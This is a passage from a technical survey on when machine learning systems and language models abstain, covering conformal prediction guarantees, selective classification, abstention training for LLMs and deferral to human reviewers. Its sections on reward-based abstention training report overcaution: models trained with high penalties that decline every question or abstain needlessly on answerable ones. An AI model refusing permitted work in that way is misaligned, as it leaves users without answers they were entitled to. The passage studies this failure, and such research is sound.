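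This works because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds regardless of the quality of the model's probabilities, though a poor model produces larger sets.

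The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but selfies sent to a food classifier violate the condition if the calibration set had none. If the classifier gives a selfie 94% for pizza, the prediction set contains only "pizza", so the system answers.

Statisticians call the 90% figure "coverage", although it differs from the share of inputs that a system answers. It is an average over both possible calibration sets and new inputs. For a given calibration set of 99 cases, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and for a set of 999 by about 1 point.

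The average can also hide large differences between inputs. If 90% of inputs are familiar and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, the overall figure is 90% even if the sets for the other 10% contain it only 18% of the time. The guarantee does not limit the error rate of the answers that a system gives alone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets lack the right answer, and that the system answers alone for the 400 sets that contain a single answer. If all 100 failures are among those 400, a quarter of the answers it gives alone are wrong.

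### Conformal abstention for language models

A language model can phrase an answer in too many ways for a developer to list and score them all. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead had the system either give one answer or abstain. The system takes the model's main answer, samples ten more, and uses the model to judge how many match the main one. It answers if the number of matches reaches a threshold λ.

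To set λ, the developer counts a loss of 1 for each wrong answer given, and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. If L(λ) is the average loss on n calibration questions, the developer takes the smallest λ for which

[n × L(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the system getting the next question wrong. With 99 questions and a target of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set. On average, the share of new questions that get a wrong answer is then at most α.

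The researchers tested this on Gemini Pro with puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, using a 10% target and calibration sets of different sizes. With 3,200 calibration questions, one version of the method abstained on 11.7% of the test questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. With 15, it abstained on 49.5% on average, because a set that small leaves no room for a single error.

This target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong meets a 10% target even though its selective risk is 25%. In the Gemini test the difference was small, with wrong answers on 8.2% of all questions and about 9.3% of those answered.

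The automatic grader was a bigger source of doubt, because a manual check of 100 answers found four grading mistakes. The researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, which would put it above the target. Like other checks for agreement, the method also misses wrong answers that the model repeats every time. If the model does this on more than a fraction α of all questions, the system can meet the target only by abstaining on every question.

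More recent methods control the error rate among the answers given. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two, COIN and LEC. COIN uses an upper confidence bound, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. LEC is less conservative because it works with averages. At a 10% error target, LEC requires an average of nine right answers for each wrong one.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from coverage instead. The developer chooses the share of questions to withhold, α, and a formula gives a minimum for accuracy on the rest:

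accuracy ≥ (1 − β) / [1 − α + 1/(n + 1)] × c/n.

Here c is the number of the n calibration questions that the model gets right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the developer lets it answer 60% of new questions. If at least 84% of its right answers pass the threshold, accuracy on the answered questions should be at least 0.84/0.601 × 0.5, or about 70%. The formula uses accuracy on the calibration set in place of the model's true accuracy, so it is reliable only for large calibration sets. In tests on six datasets, the method averaged 75% accuracy on answered questions, which was higher than the alternatives.

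### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction can also be used to decide when a machine should ask a person for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

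A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the system keeps the options that meet a conformal cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 20%, and the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one. Both stay, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one option stays, the robot carries it out.

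The researchers calibrated the system on 400 labelled situations. To make the guarantee hold with 99% confidence for that particular set, they used a stricter target. For an 85% success rate, their formula implies calibrating for a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the lowest probability the right option had at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

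The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method and with a robot that never asks for help. The simpler method adds options, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passes a fixed level. That level was tuned in simulation to give the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo, so the main difference between the two is how often the robot asks.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
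|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo needed less help than the simpler method to reach the same success rate, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model, the rate of correct plans in the kitchen scenarios stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

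The guarantee applies to the choice of plan and assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly, can carry out the plan, and gets the right answer from the person. In the kitchen, the share of tasks completed was 11 points lower than the share of correct plans because the first two assumptions sometimes failed. The guarantee also combines tasks done with and without help. The robot acted alone in 33% of the kitchen tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a task the robot did alone, about 39% of its unaided plans were wrong.

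Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests and extend the method to other tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes training the language model to produce smaller conformal sets, which led to a lower request rate than the alternatives tested. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies conformal guarantees to translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot must do and in what order. Other researchers have used conformal prediction to plan for several robots at once.

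### Rare cases and unequal groups

A guarantee about a system's average error rate can hold even if the system fails on every rare case. Suppose one input in 1,000 shows a kind of object in the road that the system always misjudges. A calibration set of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of containing no such input. Even if the system answers every such input wrongly, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate, so a guarantee of at most 1% error can still hold.

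Raising the confidence threshold can also disadvantage larger groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets on which models tend to rely on shortcuts. They split each dataset into groups by correct label and shortcut feature. As they raised the threshold, average accuracy on the answered cases increased in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group increased less or even fell.

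In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the shortcut is words such as "not". When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of faces and the shortcut is gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

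A stricter threshold can lower accuracy because a shortcut can make a network confident in its errors. Suppose a network gets 40 of a group's 100 pictures right. If a stricter threshold keeps 30 of its 60 errors but only 10 of its 40 right answers, accuracy on the answered pictures falls from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence patterns, raising the threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and steadily decreases it if it starts below.

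In one of the collections, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated. Abstaining raises the model's average accuracy, which makes the system look safer, but it helps those patients less than others.

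Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst groups then rose consistently as the models abstained more, although small gaps remained in two datasets. This training requires a group label for every training example, which developers often lack.

Another remedy is to give each group its own threshold, which also protects against a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose 2% of a system's answers to easy questions are wrong, and 20% of its answers to hard ones. If 80% of its answers are to easy questions, its error rate is 5.6%. If that share falls to 50%, the error rate rises to 11%, even though the system handles each kind of question as well as before. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that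 a single threshold missed its 10% error target in up to 47% of trials after such a shift.

Their method sets thresholds for groups and subgroups, and tries the most specific one first. They tested it on school science questions, which they divided by difficulty. The table gives results for when the mix of difficulty levels stays the same. A trial fails if more than 10% of the answers given are wrong.

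| Model | Answered, single threshold | Answered, group thresholds | Failed trials, single threshold | Failed trials, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold should have failed in no more than 5% of trials, but it failed more often. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. But they also chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and chance variation in the test questions adds some failures. The group thresholds were much stricter than necessary. Qwen's error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% target, and its coverage fell by 37 percentage points.

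Group thresholds are also least useful for the rarest groups. When five groups and subgroups are tested together at 95% overall confidence, each needs at least 44 answers, all correct, to show an error rate below 10%. For a group with fewer answers, the system has to use a larger group's threshold or abstain.

### Recalibrating and adjusting in use

When inputs change, the most direct remedy is to label some of the new ones and reset the threshold. Salem and colleagues report that this restored their guarantees after the wording of the prompt changed. However, someone must first notice the change, and the old threshold stays in use until the new labels are ready.

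Some methods don't need examples of every bad input. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates only on well-posed questions. Its system counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's written reasoning and checks their frequency every 250 word fragments. It records the highest frequency reached on each calibration question and uses a conformal cut-off on these values as the limit. If the frequency exceeds this limit on a new question, the system stops the model, which can then abstain or ask for details.

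With a 5% target, the method wrongly stops at most 5% of well-posed questions on average, provided they resemble the calibration questions. There is no guarantee on how many flawed questions it catches. The researchers tested it with 12 models on questions unlike the calibration set and found gains in efficiency and reliability, especially in maths.

Another approach builds caution into training. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each option. The networks choose the option with the highest predicted reward, so they need no separate threshold. The researchers report surprisingly good results on unfamiliar inputs, but the approach depends on the network's predictions drifting towards a constant that favours caution.

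A system can also adjust its threshold continuously. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do this using users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers. Their system keeps a weight for each possible threshold, picks one at random according to the weights, and lowers the weights of thresholds that do badly. The loss is 0 for a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong one, and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for an abstention, where α is the target error rate and λ controls how much errors matter. With α = 10% and λ = 100, the loss is 0.99 for a wrong answer and 0.11 for an abstention. Answering then has a lower expected loss than abstaining if the chance of an error is below about 11%, which is close to the target.

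One piece of feedback can update many thresholds. If the system gives an answer with a confidence of 0.7 and the user marks it wrong, the system would have made the same mistake at any threshold up to 0.7. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at any threshold above the answer's confidence.

The guarantee holds even if the inputs change distribution or a malicious user chooses them. Over T questions, the expected number of errors above the target grows at most in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the bound on the average excess per question. In tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, the method controlled selective risk when questions changed or an adversary chose them, while still answering a competitive share of questions.

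This approach suits a chatbot better than a car, because the threshold adjusts only after users have received wrong answers. It also relies on users recognising those answers as wrong, which they often can't do when they ask about something they don't know. The guarantee covers a long-run average, so it allows a burst of errors when a new kind of input first arrives.

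## Training language models to say they do not know

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" itself, instead of using a confidence threshold to withhold answers it has already produced. They can either give it examples to imitate or reward it for abstaining at the right times. The model then does not need a separate confidence score when it is used, but it may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

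### Examples to imitate

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built training examples from a model's own mistakes:

1. The model answers every question in a training set, and the developer checks the answers.
2. The developer writes out each question with its correct answer, then adds "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
3. The model trains on these texts with the usual cross-entropy loss.

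After the trained model answers a question, the system prompts it to state whether it is sure. A simpler version replaces the correct answer in the training data with an expression of uncertainty for each question the model got wrong.

The training labels have to be based on what the particular model knows, because one model may know a fact that another lacks. Labelling a fact the model knows "I don't know" teaches it to withhold that fact. Training the model on the correct answer to a question it can't answer can also do harm, because it learns to produce a specific name or place with nothing to base it on.

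Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect in Google's PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 56% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. A model trained on facts it had sometimes got right scored 98% on the same questions. The damage also spread between subjects. For example, training on unknown locations could cause errors about who founded a company.

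When a fine-tuned model meets a question it cannot answer, it probably imitates the replies paired with such questions in its training data, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 paper that cites earlier work on this point. The model therefore invents a fact if those replies were specific facts, and should abstain if they were "I don't know".

Gekhman and colleagues tested the second case with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. Trained on the real answers, the model answered every test question and got at best 43% right. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unknown facts, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, the change lost about 7 right answers (from 43 to 36) and avoided about 35 wrong ones (from 57 to 22), which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does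 less than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta followed the same principle with Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

The main version of R-Tuning still trains on the correct answers to unknown questions, but limits the harm by doing so for only one pass. On three sets of unanswerable questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model declined 95–99% of the questions after R-Tuning and 18–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These sets contain no answerable questions, so they don't measure how often a model declines questions it could answer. Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. In one test of how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, R-Tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 64 to 77 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78 to 75.

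### Rewards for three outcomes

Labels also go out of date as the model changes during training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring replies from the current model. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model answers each question several times. A reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

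Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times and gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The table compares a right-or-wrong reward (1 or 0) with a three-way reward (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong).

| Reply | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

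The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as much as errors, while the three-way reward encourages them on this question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that eleven leading models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when the prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. (The four commercial models in the later SimpleQA experiment responded more to such prompts, though not enough.) The researchers therefore trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths, each with a different penalty. The table gives results for three of them, with scores per 100 problems at penalties of 1 and 10 points.

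| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lost one right answer per 100 problems and avoided five wrong ones. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about 25 more right answers and avoided 3.5 more wrong ones, or roughly seven right answers lost for each error avoided.

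A developer who wants several levels of caution may need several models. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. They also passed each problem to the most cautious model first, then to less cautious ones until one answered. With four models, this method got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, which was about the same as using only the model trained with a penalty of 1.

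### When a model abstains on everything

A high penalty can also make training fail. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle and scored zero. This was far from the best strategy, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even with the penalty set at 20.

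*KARL* (2026) describes how fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can lead a model to stop trying to answer. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, so the model does it more. Once every reply to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the rewards do not push the model to try answering again. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model also pulls the model back less as the reward signal fades.

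Collapse into constant abstention isn't inevitable. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones.

To prevent needless abstention, the method in *TIAR* adjusts the advantage of abstaining to each question's difficulty. If p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right, the method adds 1 − 2p̂. In the group of eight above, p̂ is 2/6, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If five of six attempts had been right, it would subtract 0.67. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment improved the F1 score for abstention on 17 of 31 sets of questions and barely changed average accuracy, which was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. This is weak evidence that the adjustment helps, because chance alone would produce 17 or more improvements about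 a third of the time and the researchers ran the training only once.

### Rewarding a useful explanation

A model can also learn to decline without helping the user. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to prevent this by rewarding explanations of what information is missing. Their 3-billion-parameter model received the following rewards, plus a point for using the right format.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
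|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

These rewards train a narrower skill than the three-way reward does. On an answerable question, abstaining scores worse than a wrong answer, so a model that is unsure of a fact scores better by guessing. Even if the model can explain its abstention perfectly, abstaining raises its expected reward only when the question is more than 50% likely to be flawed, or more than 67% if the model is certain to answer a sound question correctly.

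The researchers first trained the model on 4,600 written examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table compares the resulting model with other versions on the researchers' own test.

| Version | Right, answerable | Needless "I don't know" | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct explanation, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
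| Original with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Full training (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No written examples first | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Full training improved on the original model in everything except needless abstention, which rose slightly. The last row suggests that including unanswerable questions in training had a larger drawback. A model trained similarly but without them got 10 points more of the answerable questions right, partly because it almost never declined to answer. Five examples in the prompt produced most of the gain in abstention without any training.

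The model trained without the written examples declined almost as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1, but most of its refusals were unhelpful. Only 13% correctly identified the problem, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1.

The training transferred unevenly to other questions. The researchers had built their test from the same sources as the written training examples. On Abstain-QA, a separate multiple-choice test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30% to 40%.

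### Learning from one example

If a model already abstains when a prompt allows it to, it can learn to abstain without the prompt. *AbstentionOPSD* describes how to train this behaviour with a single problem, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem does not give the initial rate.

The model writes 32 attempts at the problem without special instructions. A frozen copy gets the same problem, along with an instruction to answer if possible and abstain if not. For each word fragment of an attempt, the method compares the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next fragment v:

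D = Σ_v p_model(v) × ln[p_model(v) / p_copy(v)].

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to continuing with an invented rate and 20% to stopping, while the copy assigns 30% and 70%. Then D is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Training reduces the average D, which brings the model's probabilities closer to those of its instructed copy. The researchers made ten of these updates without supplying correct answers or labels. They tested the models on 744 questions in maths, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable.

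| Model | Method | Right, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Instruction in the prompt | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training on the payphone problem | 83.8% | 64.1% |

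The benefit depends on how many unanswerable questions users ask. If every correct response counts equally, training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem beats keeping the instruction in the prompt only when more than 22% of questions are unanswerable, and 54% were in the test. The payphone problem worked better than any other problem the researchers tried. They proposed a rule for choosing a problem in advance, based on the initial value of D, but its top two choices scored 82.5% and 83.9% overall, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 81.9% for the instruction alone.

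The model could be learning to recognise the wording of trick questions, so the researchers restored the sentence with the initial rate and trained on that version instead. Abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 46%, so the gain depended on the missing rate. Five short prompts with something missing but no maths raised abstention to 77% on average. Missing information may not explain everything, though, because training on another answerable arithmetic problem raised abstention to 61%.

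The training seems to have changed how the model responded to flaws it could already detect. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still answered 43% of those. After training, it answered 4.5% of the questions where it identified the missing information. A probe trained on the original model's activations detected flawed questions equally well before and after training. The model also continued to refuse harmful requests, which had been a concern because the two kinds of refusal may share internal mechanisms. It refused 98% of harmful requests, up from 94%, and still refused no harmless ones.

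The method can't help when the instructed copy also fails to detect a problem, as happens with many false memories. It also made the model decline to answer more of the hardest science questions, where the model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

### Does abstention training beat a threshold?

A trained model may make fewer errors because it has learned when to abstain, or because the training also improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two. If a model originally gets a share r₀ of questions wrong, and a method then answers a share c of them, the error rate on the answered questions is

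r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a method withholds its answers to 300 questions, including 240 it had got wrong. That leaves 160 errors in 700 answers, or 22.9%. If training also corrects 50 of the remaining wrong answers but makes 15 right ones wrong, the errors fall to 125, or 17.9%. G_dis is then 80% (240 of 300) and G_ans is 5% (a net 35 of 700).

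The researchers applied this to TruthRL, which uses GRPO with the three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1. They compared it with the untrained model plus a semantic-entropy threshold, using three models and three sets of trivia questions. G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold, so the training hardly improved the choice of which questions to leave unanswered. It did improve the answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%.

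This suggests training a model only to answer well, then using a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains. The researchers trained the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to it to estimate confidence. The method still requires reinforcement learning, but the model never learns to abstain. The table gives average error rates on answered questions, with thresholds set so that every method in a row has the same coverage. UCPO is a variant of abstention training in which the rewards change.

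| Abstention training | Error rate | Untrained model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The results against TruthRL were more even. The accuracy-trained model did much better on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but slightly worse on average on the other two models.

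The threshold's clearer advantage is that developers can change it after training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which should have raised the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. Yet the model's coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

The comparison covers only trivia questions with known answers, not questions with missing details, where *AbstentionOPSD* improved abstention. Developers may also have to refit the probe when the questions change, because probes transfer poorly to new tasks.

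### Finding the answer instead

When a model lacks a published fact, searching for it is usually more useful than abstaining. Both decisions require the model to detect that it can't answer from memory. *TIAR* describes a 2025 method that uses this overlap by training a model to call a search tool for questions it can't answer and later replacing the search with an abstention.

Giving a model search changes which questions it should decline, so its training labels have to change too. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes labeling each example with either the correct answer or a refusal, depending on whether the model can answer it with the documents retrieved.

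Rewards need a similar adjustment. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) presents a method for search agents that first estimates p, the chance that the agent will answer a question correctly. The average reward for attempting an answer is p and the reward for abstaining starts at 1 − p, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when p is below 0.5. To prevent collapse, the method also compares the agent's abstention rate on each batch of questions with the expected rate, 1 minus the average p. If the average p is 0.7 and the agent abstains on half the batch instead of 30%, the method lowers the reward for abstaining.

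### Saying why it stopped

Search can't recover a detail that the user left out, so the system has to identify what is missing and ask for it. *EARS* describes how Shopify, an e-commerce company, trained this behaviour in an assistant for merchants. A large model, the coordinator, passes each request to a smaller *sub-agent* that specialises in one task, such as finding groups of customers. If the sub-agent can't do the task, it returns a short explanation and one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, lacks necessary information, needs a function the sub-agent doesn't have, or belongs with another sub-agent.

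One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, although the system has no filters for gender or age. The original sub-agent searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant reported that no customers matched. After training, the sub-agent replied that those filters were unavailable, so the assistant could tell the merchant and suggest filters that do exist, such as location or past purchases. If the sub-agent had replied only "I don't know", the assistant would have avoided the false report but had no alternatives to suggest.

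The researchers had several language models label past requests and kept an abstention label only when all of them agreed. They then trained the sub-agents on about 12,800 ordinary requests and 1,100 that called for abstention. Training raised the average share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. When the researchers only described the four reasons for abstaining in the prompt, the share was 70.5%. All of the improvement from training came from the customer-search agent, which rose from 61.9% to 82.7%. The business-statistics agent stayed at 75% because fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention.

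Human experts also compared the two systems on 2,000 requests from June 2026 and rated 71.5% of sessions successful with the old system and 84% with the new one. Training cost about $3,300, as much as having one language model check 366,000 requests before the sub-agent answers. When the sub-agents abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they failed to abstain on 30% of the requests where they should have. In those cases the coordinator received a result that looked normal, so it had no reason to ask the merchant anything.

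## Deciding which cases go to a person

Low confidence shows that a model's answer is doubtful, but not that a person would do better. A case should go to a person only if they are likely to improve on the model's answer by enough to justify the time and money spent asking them.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, whoever makes it, and a review costs 5. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, letting it stand costs 100(1 − p) on average. Sending the case to a perfect reviewer costs 5, so the model should answer when p is above 95%. A reviewer who errs on 4% of these cases costs 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9, which lowers the threshold to 91%. In general, if an error costs E, a review costs C, and the reviewer errs on a share e of such cases, the model should answer when

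p > 1 − e − C/E.

Like the earlier rule for when to abstain, this one works only if p is accurate. The value of e must also be the reviewer's error rate on the case in question, not their overall rate. Suppose a model is 60% confident about a blurred scan that a radiologist would misread 38% of the time, and 85% confident about a clear scan of a rare condition that the radiologist would misread 2% of the time. For the blurred scan, the expected loss is 5 + 38 = 43 if the radiologist reviews it and 40 if the model decides. For the clear scan, it is 7 with review and 15 without, so the radiologist should review the clear scan even though the model is more confident about it.

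### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which trains a model to take account of the person who will decide the cases it passes on. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If it were trained to defer based only on its own accuracy, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide. Older methods such as Chow's apply the same penalty to every rejected case, which the paper shows is equivalent to assuming that the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

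Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss for the whole system as

L(h, r) = average of [1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1)].

h(x) is the classifier's answer, m is the person's answer and y is the correct answer. The system defers to the person when r(x) = 1. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so L is the share of cases in which whoever decided was wrong. A developer can add the cost of a review to the second term. Without that cost, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

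Networks learn through small adjustments, which don't work well with a loss that jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it on a smoother loss:

−log S_y − 1(m = y) × log S_defer,

where S_y and S_defer are the softmax values for the right label and for deferring. The first term favours the right label on every example, and the second favours deferring on examples that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model which fully minimises this loss follows the best rule. If its best label is 70% likely to be right and the person is 90% likely to be right, the two outputs settle at 0.7/1.9 = 37% and 0.9/1.9 = 47%, so the system defers. If the person is only 60% likely to be right, the outputs are 44% and 38%, and the system answers.

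Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise in the cases people handle badly. Suppose 60% of a clinic's scans are of adults and 40% of children. Its radiologist is right on 99% of the adults' scans and 70% of the children's, while a small network trained on all the scans is right on 85% of each group. If the radiologist reads the adults' scans and the network reads the children's, together they get 93.4% right. A network specialised for children might reach 95% on their scans, which would raise the combined figure to 97.4%, even if it became useless for adults.

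Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 datasets with a similar structure. When the loss ignored the correct label on examples that the person got right, joint training beat a method that trains the two parts separately by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With the other settings they tried, the two methods did equally well. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated experts who knew some of the ten labels perfectly and guessed the rest, joint training's average advantage was about 1 point. With only 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew five labels, it was almost 8 points.

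### Data on human decisions

To teach a model when to defer to a person, a developer needs examples that include the input, the right answer and a person's decision. Such examples are scarce. For example, a hospital's records may show that a radiologist cleared a patient but not whether the patient had cancer.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a method that needs fewer human decisions. They used CIFAR-10 pictures, each labelled by about fifty people, and simulated an average person by drawing one of those labels at random. The simulated person labelled 91% of cats and 98% of horses correctly. They trained a model on 5,000 such pictures to predict when the person would err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing human decisions for 50,000 others.

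| Who decides | Accuracy | Share answered by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95.2% | None |
| Classifier and person, trained separately | 95.1% | 79% |
| Classifier and person, trained jointly | 96.3% | 52% |

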